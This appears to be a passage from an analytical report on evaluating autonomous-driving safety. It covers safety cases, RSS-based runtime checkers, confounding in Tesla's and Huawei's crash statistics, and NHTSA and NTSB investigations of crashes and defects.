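Waymo and Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, have published much more of their reasoning. Waymo's 2023 account of its safety case sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the way the company operates its fleet. A follow-up in 2025 sets out criteria and responsibilities for approving each software release. The top claim in Aurora's framework, published in 2021, is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The main sub-claims are that the vehicles are proficient,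 fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and Aurora divides each of these into more specific claims.

Outsiders can examine these frameworks for missing claims, but they can't check most of the evidence, which is private. Waymo has gone further by publishing crash comparisons. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. This is useful evidence about injuries, but a fleet would need to drive about five times as far without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

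The comparison is partly unfair to Tesla and Huawei. Waymo and Aurora operate vehicles without supervising drivers, so their systems are clearly within the scope of UL 4600, whereas a supervised system needs a different safety argument, with more evidence about the driver. But Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and for those it makes the same kind of claim as Waymo.

### A simpler program that checks the policy

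A maker can add a runtime check to limit what an untested policy can do. Several times a second, the policy proposes a path, and a simpler program, the checker, compares it with a few rules, such as keeping a safe distance and staying on the road. If the path breaks a rule, the checker replaces it, usually with a braking command. Engineers can write the rules down, derive requirements for them and test the checker separately, which they can't do with the policy. The safety case then needs only a weaker claim about the policy, because the checker will stop some of its mistakes from being carried out.

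There is some evidence that simple rules help learned policies. When Gao and colleagues removed the hand-written rule limiting Lao Siji's speed behind other vehicles, it caused far more front collisions in simulation. However, that rule was part of the ordinary driving code, not an independent checker. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

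### Calculating a safe following distance

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because no action can guarantee that on a motorway with traffic on every side.

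For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

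Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. If ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the formula gives

d = 13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 − 48.2 ≈ 35 metres,

or a gap of about 1.3 seconds. These parameters are only examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones, because each is an assumption about what road users may reasonably expect of each other.

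If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has to respond within time ρ and then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision starts from the fact that no collision can occur while the gap is safe. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required braking, and once it is safe again, the same reasoning applies. A checker can also calculate a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest, which keeps the computation manageable in dense traffic.

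The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes. Raising B from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap in the example to about 45 metres. Assuming the front car could stop instantly increases it to 83 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because driving so defensively would obstruct normal traffic. The proof therefore shows that a car follows the rule, but people still have to decide how cautious the rule should be.

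### When the checker has the same blind spot

The formula needs the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. If these come from the network that also guides the driving, a perception fault can mislead both the policy and the checker. Suppose the perception system reports a stationary car on the motorway as moving at 100 km/h. The checker calculates a safe gap of 35 metres instead of the correct 83, and accepts a plan that leads to a crash. If the network misses the car altogether, the checker has no gap to calculate. Missed detections also feature in the American crash investigations.

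Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from the driving rules. They propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers can establish the rate for each subsystem with about 95,000 hours of recordings with no dangerous errors.

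This calculation depends on a weak assumption, that the two subsystems fail independently. If one in 1,000 of the first subsystem's errors has a cause that also makes the second fail, such as dense fog, both fail at once about every 32 million hours, more than 30 times the target rate. Testing each subsystem separately wouldn't reveal this. The assessor would need enough simultaneous recordings from all the sensors to measure how often the errors coincide.

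In FSD Supervised, low sun could affect both the camera-based policy and any checker that uses the same images. A checker with a separately trained network would still help with some faults, such as when only one network fails to recognise an unfamiliar object. Cars with Huawei ADS can also have lidar and radar, and a checker that relied mainly on those would be less likely to fail at the same time as a camera-based policy. But if one network combines all the sensor data and both the policy and the checker use its output, its mistakes affect both.

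When Huawei launched ADS 3 in 2024, it described a separate safety layer alongside the end-to-end network. It presented this "instinct safety network" as a last line of defence, together with a collision-avoidance system for hazards ahead, beside and behind the car. As its name implies, the safety layer is itself a trained network. It may catch many of the end-to-end network's errors, but engineers can't prove its behaviour the way they can prove a property of the RSS formula. It is also unclear how much perception the two networks share and which one can override the other.

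Automatic emergency braking is a more common kind of runtime check. It usually acts only when a crash is close, so it interferes less with normal driving than a rule that enforces a 35-metre gap. But braking that late may reduce the speed of a crash without preventing it. An outsider could measure how much protection such a system adds by feeding unsafe plans to a test car on a track, first with the emergency braking on and then with it off. This would need the maker's help, since a car from a showroom doesn't accept plans from outside.

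### The cost of braking for nothing

A checker that brakes when nothing is wrong can cause a crash, because the vehicle behind may be too close to stop. Even a very low error rate produces many false interventions. Suppose a checker examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. It will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 40,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, that is about 1,440 times a day. If a car needed the checker only once in 10,000 hours, there would be 360 false interventions for every useful one.

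Drivers who have experienced several false interventions may switch the system off or press the accelerator to override the braking, even when it is needed. In a driverless car, repeated stops can block a junction or leave passengers in a dangerous place.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for several consecutive warnings, but this delays its response. An extra 0.3 seconds raises the response time in the RSS example from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and the safe gap from 35 to about 47 metres. Raising the threshold for intervening also reduces false alarms, but it lets through some unsafe plans. Braking gently at the first warning and hard only if the danger persists may be a better compromise, because braking gently by mistake is much less dangerous than making an emergency stop by mistake.

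Silent trials are a good way to measure this trade-off. A maker can run the checker in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes and count how often it would have intervened when the drive continued safely. The trial reveals less about missed dangers, because situations where the checker should have acted are rare and a human driver has usually already dealt with them.

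## Crash statistics from customers' cars

Tesla's central safety claim is that its cars crash less often with FSD Supervised switched on. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports that by November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. The advantage over other Teslas is much smaller. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news report from July, gives North American figures of one major crash per 5.5 million miles with FSD Supervised and one per 2.2 million in Teslas driven manually with safety features such as emergency braking, a ratio of 2.5.

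Chance can't explain a gap that large in North America, where Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* counts 830 major crashes in about 4.4 billion miles with the system. The European figures are much less certain. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that from April to August 2026, customers in five countries had 12 crashes in 102.1 million km with the system on and 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer crashes, but with only 12 crashes with the system on, random variation alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 2.4 to 8. In July, before the first highway crash, Tesla put its European highway advantage at 8.5 times. By late August, after three highway crashes, the figure was 5.1.

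### Which crashes count

Tesla explains its method most fully in *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for European regulators. Tesla counts a crash as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and as minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It attributes a crash to FSD Supervised if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

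These definitions suit collisions between cars but can miss collisions with people. If a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. The crash could kill the pedestrian and still fall below Tesla's threshold for a minor crash. Tesla acknowledges in its public account of the method that some fatal crashes do not trigger an airbag or are hard to detect.

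Tesla's five-second limit includes crashes in which the driver takes over at the last moment. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. The longer window includes more crashes that the system did not contribute to, but also some that it helped cause, for example by stopping in a live lane before the driver took over. Tesla could publish both counts to show how much the choice of window affects the total.

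It is also unclear which crashes the European comparison includes. Its rate for manual driving is nearly three times the rate of major crashes that Tesla reported for manually driven cars across Europe in 2025, so the comparison probably includes minor crashes. The 4.1 is not directly comparable with the North American 2.5.

### Huawei's holiday figures

Huawei publishes different statistics. For the seven-day National Day holiday in October 2026, Gasgoo's *Huawei Qiankun National Day Travel Report* (2026) lists 1.597 million active Huawei ADS users, 58,200 "potential collisions" averted, 20.92 million fatigue alerts and 54.75 million distraction warnings. Gasgoo presents the number of interventions as proof that drivers rely on the system.

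None of these figures is a crash rate, and none has a comparison group. An averted collision is an event that Huawei's own software classified as dangerous, so a system that often braked unnecessarily could record more of them than a better system. The average of about 34 distraction warnings per active user in a week could mean that the monitoring is sensitive, that many drivers look away, or both.

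### How the mix of roads creates a benefit

Suppose a driver assistance system has no effect on safety. With or without it, cars crash 0.2 times per million km on motorways and once per million km in cities (these rates are invented). The only difference is where people use it:

| | Share of distance on motorways | Motorway crash rate | City crash rate | Overall crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
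| System on | 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Manual driving | 40% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

The overall crash rate is 47% lower with the system on, although the system prevented no crashes. Even if the system made driving 25% more dangerous on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be 0.45, still a third below the rate for manual driving. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, the type of road) affects both the use of the system and the number of crashes.

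Tesla's data contain a milder version of the same problem. *Article 39* breaks down miles and major crashes in North America from January to October 2025 by type of road, with rates per million miles:

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD crash rate | Manual crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
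| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Overall, manually driven cars with active safety features had 2.5 times as many major crashes per mile as cars using FSD Supervised. If FSD Supervised had covered the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, with its own crash rate on each type of road, the ratio would have been about 1.9. The same adjustment reduces the European figure from 4.1 to about 3.1. The difference in roads therefore accounts for only part of Tesla's advantage.

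A changing mix of roads can also make a system look worse. Motorhead argues that FSD Supervised became less safe in 2026, citing crashes that rose faster than miles. By its own figures, the share of FSD miles driven off highways grew from 36% to 42% in the same period. At the 2025 crash rates for each road type, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

### Switching off when driving gets hard

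Adjusting for road type doesn't account for differences between city streets. Tesla says in *Article 39* that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that readers should not treat its comparisons as proof of cause and effect. Reuters (2026) cites research showing that drivers often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe.

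Drivers' choices about where to use the system could have a large effect on its recorded crash rate. Suppose the hardest tenth of city kilometres produces half of all city crashes, and drivers switch the system off only on those stretches. If the system is exactly as safe as a human everywhere else, its recorded crash rate will be 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the city average, and it will appear to prevent 44% of crashes. Real drivers are less selective than this, but even partial selection could produce a good share of the gap that remains in Tesla's data.

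### Newer cars and different drivers

Newer cars crash less often for reasons unrelated to driver assistance, including better emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Teslas in the United States are 4.1 years old on average, according to Reuters, while the average for all vehicles is 12.8 years.

Tesla's own figures show 1.18 major crashes per million miles of manual driving for early Teslas without active safety features, and 0.51 for newer ones. That ratio of 2.3 is nearly as large as the unadjusted gap between FSD Supervised and manual driving, although neither group was using FSD. Some of the difference may be due to the owners rather than the cars.

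Comparing Teslas only with similarly equipped Teslas removes most of the effect of vehicle age, but not the effect of differences between drivers. Young drivers crash more per mile than middle-aged ones. If people who pay for FSD Supervised are older or more careful than other Tesla owners, their cars would crash less whether or not the system was on. Tesla's tables do not separate drivers by age or compare the same people with and without access to the system.

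The best sign of a real improvement is that the major crash rate with FSD Supervised on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving fell by only 2%. A fixed difference between the two groups can't explain these different trends. But the system's mileage more than quadrupled over the same period, so the people using it and the streets where they used it probably changed too. The system's major crash rate did not improve on highways, where most of the miles are driven.

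The result also depends on which human drivers Tesla compares FSD with. Tesla owners driving manually in Europe had 0.117 major crashes per million highway miles, almost the same as the 0.118 for FSD Supervised in North America. European and North American roads differ too much for this to be a fair comparison, but it shows that a different baseline can easily remove an advantage.

### The Reuters examination

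The largest multiples come from Tesla's comparison with the average American vehicle. Tesla estimates that average by dividing total national vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It has no matching national figures for highways or minor crashes, so it estimates both using ratios from its own manually driven fleet.

Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for a Reuters examination of these statistics, published in May 2026. Ten said the figures amounted to misleading marketing. Their most serious objection was that Tesla counted only crashes with airbag deployment in its own cars but compared them with all tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla had claimed that its cars travelled ten times as far between crashes when using FSD or Autopilot. Marco Benedetti, a University of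 Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison and got a factor of about three. He said even this didn't show that FSD was three times safer, because the method's other flaws remained.

In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot miles from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times, but it kept the mismatched crash definitions. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called the revised report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

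Tesla also gave such figures to regulators. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (June 2026), the company sent the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, a link to its safety report in 2024. In April 2026, it sent Swedish officials slides with the sevenfold claim. Tesla also claimed in the slides that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, which assumes that Teslas using FSD replace every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles. RDW told Reuters that it relies on its own tests and analyses, not on marketing claims.

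Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions for either article, but its published method offers a partial defence. Tesla says the tow-away database is the closest match to its definition of a major crash, concedes that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction, and calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct. Tesla is right about the fleet comparison, which is a good reason to quote the ratio of 2.5 instead of seven or nine.

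### What insurance claims show

Insurers can avoid one of these problems by counting all the claims for a car, whether or not the system was on at the time. If drivers switch it off before difficult junctions, crashes there still count. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation, using police crash reports and insurance claims. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent.

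Those systems mainly kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, so the findings don't carry over directly to FSD Supervised or Huawei ADS. A real benefit may also be too diluted to detect in insurance data if owners use a system for only a small part of their driving. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that drivers crash less when they have help with steering and braking.

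### What the supervising driver hides

Even a perfectly matched comparison of FSD Supervised with manual driving would, like the Dutch mileage record, measure the human and the policy together, so it would miss the mistakes that drivers correct. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, trained safety drivers intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights (2.5%) and at 191 of 2,707 stop signs (7.1%), but Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. Many of those interventions may have prevented only a traffic offence. Still, a car that needs help at one traffic light in 40 is far from ready to drive alone, and its crash record would not show this.

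Drivers can also become less attentive as the policy improves, and this can raise the crash rate. Suppose a policy makes one mistake every 100,000 km that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene, and the driver catches 99% of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every 10 million km. A new version makes half as many such mistakes, so drivers relax and catch only 96% of them. The car now crashes once every 5 million km, twice as often as before.

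Tesla argues that drivers stay alert when using FSD Supervised. In *Article 39*, it reports a third as many fatigue events per mile on highways with the system as in manual driving, and driver-monitoring warnings shortly before only 2.5% of lane changes. It also found that drivers checked their mirrors or surroundings slightly more often before changing lanes with the system on, but these were mainly Tesla's own test drivers, whose job is to watch. The fatigue figures come from customers, but they don't account for time of day, and drivers may choose to use the system when they are less tired.

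An attentive driver also needs enough time to take over. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers at motorway speed took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies, which included many emergencies, found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 75 metres. Most of these experiments began with a warning, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 system may first have to notice that the policy has made a mistake.

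### Waymo's matched comparisons

Waymo's cars have no driver to mask the policy's errors by correcting them, or to switch it off before a difficult junction, so every mile and every crash counts towards the system's record. Waymo still has to find comparable human driving. According to Reuters, it uses crash data from the cities where it operates and adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods its cars drive through. It compares its cars with human drivers on the same outcomes, such as airbag deployment or serious injury, and publishes the work with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

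A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with modern safety features. Newer safety features therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

These comparisons are also imperfect, because Waymo chooses its service areas and maintains its cars more consistently than most private owners do. Comparisons of severe crashes are more reliable, since so many minor human crashes go unreported, but fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a conclusive comparison. This method suits Tesla's driverless taxis much better than FSD Supervised, because no adjustment for roads or neighbourhoods can separate the software's performance from that of the human supervising it.

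### What a fair comparison would need

Outsiders can count many American crashes because carmakers must report them to NHTSA, but the reports don't include the miles driven. In a June 2026 letter, American senators told NHTSA that the Reuters findings exposed dangerous gaps in its data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). European regulators have received more detailed data from Tesla but have kept it secret, according to Reuters. An ETSC spokesman suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify.

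That researcher would need a record of every crash, including those with pedestrians and cyclists that deployed no airbag, and how long before each crash the system was last active. The miles driven with and without the system would need the same details as the crashes: road, weather, time of day, software version, vehicle model and the driver's approximate age. An anonymous code for each driver would let the researcher compare the same person's driving with and without the system. To assess the policy itself as well as the driver and system together, the researcher would also need a record of the driver's interventions, with enough sensor data to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted. Huawei would have to supply the same records from every carmaker that sells its system.

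Even these records couldn't show every reason why a driver switched the system on. Tesla could avoid this problem with an experiment that offers free access to a random half of a large group of owners who don't have the system, then compares all the crashes in both halves, whether or not the system was on. If the owners with access used it for 30% of their miles and it prevented 48% of major crashes on those miles, as the road-adjusted ratio of 1.9 implies, their major crashes would fall by about 14%. At the crash rate of manually driven Teslas, detecting this drop with 80% probability would take roughly 280,000 cars in each half, each driving 5,000 miles over six months. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

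## Crash investigations and defect probes in the United States

NHTSA can demand many of the records an outsider would need to check Tesla's crash figures, and a manufacturer that won't answer its questions risks a fine. It doesn't approve driver assistance systems before sale, so it uses crash reports, complaints and news stories to look for defects in cars that customers already drive.

### How NHTSA learns about crashes

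Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. For systems at Level 3 and above, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and must report many minor crashes monthly. Penalties for late, incomplete or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

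These rules cover pedestrian collisions even when no airbag deploys, so they include some that Tesla's own statistics can miss. But the five-day period begins only when the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's data, a news story or a lawsuit. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla* reports that NHTSA opened an audit after finding numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crash. The delay alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules, because the company may have learned of some crashes late.

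In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, despite a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from it (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)). It also declined to require companies to report near misses, because reporting them would add to the companies' workload. If FSD Supervised starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, NHTSA will usually hear about it only if the driver complains.

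### From a report to a recall

When reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA's defects office opens a preliminary evaluation. The office estimates how many vehicles may have the fault, looks for similar incidents and questions the manufacturer. It then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers' cars, and NHTSA typically completes it within 18 months. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. A manufacturer can start a recall itself at any time, and the law requires it to tell NHTSA about safety defects.

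### Glare, fog and dust

The visibility inquiry began with four crashes, including one in November 2023 in which a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported that crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to its software for detecting when the cameras' view has degraded. By the time NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more incidents. The inquiry then covered 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

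The focus of NHTSA's investigation also changed. In October 2024, the agency was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By March 2026, it described the suspected defect as a failure to detect degraded camera visibility and warn the driver. Warnings are crucial in a Level 2 system because the driver may still see the road well when low sun blinds a camera, and so have no reason to suspect that the system can't detect the vehicle ahead.

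In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving policy and the warning software both failed, which can happen when a policy and a runtime check depend on the same cameras.

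Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time. An earlier warning can still come too late, so the update might not have prevented these three crashes, and Tesla did not claim that it might have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had publicly claimed in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras.

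Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported these crashes to the agency during parts of the period as a result. If Tesla used the same records to calculate its published crash rates, those rates could also be too low.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to hand over

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, with Tesla's response due by 12 August. In several of them, NHTSA asked how many examples Tesla used to train and test its warning software, how many of these contained fog, glare or dust, and how often the software was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm. These requests indicate that the warning software is a trained classifier, so engineers can't check it line by line either.

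NHTSA will have to interpret the error counts carefully. If Tesla found its glare examples by searching for scenes that earlier software had flagged, the test set would contain few scenes that the software misses, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla made warnings less effective to reduce false alarms. It asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether they had led to more missed detections. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asked for the studies behind that decision.

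Another request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already submitted. NHTSA considers it relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of relying only on cameras, though the title alone proves little. NHTSA also asked about public statements that may lead drivers to expect too much. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

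No track test or simulation could produce this evidence. NHTSA is asking for what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Tesla may claim confidentiality for its answers, so outsiders may never see them. NHTSA has not announced an outcome. If the analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027, nearly four years after the pedestrian's death.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

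In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering about 2.9 million vehicles equipped with the system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines or going straight ahead from a turn-only lane.

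At least some of the cars that ran red lights appear to have stopped completely and then set off too early. A policy that had learned to follow the movement of other traffic might do this, but so might one that mistook another lane's green light for its own. The reports don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault might be repeatable. A tester choosing junctions at random would be very unlikely to pick that one, but customers drive through it regularly. NHTSA understands that Tesla has addressed the problem there, but NHTSA doesn't explain how. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the car may still fail at similar junctions. Retraining the policy could have fixed the fault at those junctions too, but it could also have changed how the car behaves elsewhere.

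By December 2025, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. Publicity about the inquiry may explain part of the increase, so it isn't good evidence that violations had become more common. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. For each crash, it asked what colour the system had assigned to the traffic light, whether that was correct, what path the car had planned and what the driver could see on the screen. It also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

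Electrek reports that Tesla received several extensions to its deadline for supplying data. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations by April 2026. NHTSA has not since announced that it is upgrading or closing the inquiry, which remains at its first stage after 14 months.

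### Drivers who trust the system too much

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates individual accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't order a recall. In March 2026, it presented its findings on two 2024 crashes of Fords using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driver assistance system. The cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact.

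The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. Ford's driver monitoring missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone that blocked the view. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB also blamed the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. Track tests with sober, attentive drivers cannot show how a system performs with an impaired, distracted one.

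The faults in Ford's BlueCruise monitoring may not apply to Tesla's FSD Supervised, which is a different system. But the NTSB also found that no federal rule requires any manufacturer's driver assistance system to record data in a crash, so a company may not have the information it needs to file the report NHTSA requires. The board recommended crash recording, automatic crash notification and performance standards for driver assistance.

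### Fatal crashes behind redacted reports

Outsiders see much less of the crash data than NHTSA does. In a crash report, a company may claim confidentiality for the system version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Journalists have tried to work around these redactions by matching Tesla's reports to known crashes.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025. One Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway and another on a motorway in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla had claimed confidentiality for all three parts of both crash reports.

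Two more fatal crashes happened in New Jersey. In one, a Model 3 drove through a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). In the other, a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases. Tesla's reports list a driver assistance system as engaged in all seven crashes.

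Because the version name is blacked out, "engaged" could refer to the more basic Autopilot or to FSD Supervised. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the end-to-end policy was driving, or which version of it. The system may also have switched off up to 30 seconds before impact, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres. NHTSA also counts a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and the car rejected the attempt. According to NHTSA, companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

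Even if the system was on, it may not have caused the crash. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The two cars that stopped on motorways may have stopped because the policy braked unnecessarily, the driver braked, the car broke down, or the system stopped the car when the driver no longer responded to warnings.

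NHTSA allows companies to request redactions and receives the full reports itself, so the redactions aren't evidence that Tesla is hiding a fault. But the case for keeping the software version secret is weak. Euro NCAP already publishes the version installed in each car it tests, and it is hard to see why the version in a crashed car should be more sensitive.

### Driverless taxis

When a car has no human controls, it is clearer that the automated system was driving. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the cars met all applicable federal standards. The day service began, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The agency will examine how far the certification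 relied on Tesla's decisions that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab. A manufacturer might argue, for instance, that a requirement for brake pedals can't apply to a car that has none.

A successful audit would provide little evidence about how well the Cybercab drives, because the federal standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection and don't set a minimum performance for a driving policy.

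A second case concerns driving itself. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition to investigate about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA has no reports of related crashes. In October 2026, the agency began evaluating the allegations to decide whether to grant the petition.

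Three videos can show that robotaxis sometimes break the speed limit, but not how often. Tesla could find out by comparing its taxis' recorded speeds with the limit on every trip through an active school zone. It could check every trip because a speed limit is much easier to specify than most driving rules. The results would also reflect the system's own behaviour, since a robotaxi has no supervising driver to slow it down.

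### Finding out why the policy acted as it did

Investigators can trace a mechanical defect to a broken part, and engineers may be able to trace a fault in hand-written software to a line of code. For an end-to-end policy, Tesla's logs may show what colour the system assigned to a traffic light, what path it planned and when it warned the driver. But the planned path may not depend on the reported colour, so if the system reported red and the car drove on, investigators couldn't tell from the log why it did so.

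Tesla could get closer to the cause by replaying the crash with the exact weights the car was using and the full sensor recordings. Engineers could change one thing, such as removing the glare or making the car in the next lane stand still, and run the same policy again. If the planned path changed, they would know the decision had depended on that feature. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for crash videos and images of the planned path, but not for the weights or such experiments.

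A replay would explain only one crash. To find out how common the fault is, engineers would have to search for other situations that trigger it. They would also need to have kept the old weights, because customers' cars may have received several newer versions by the time a regulator asks about a crash.

### What an over-the-air fix proves

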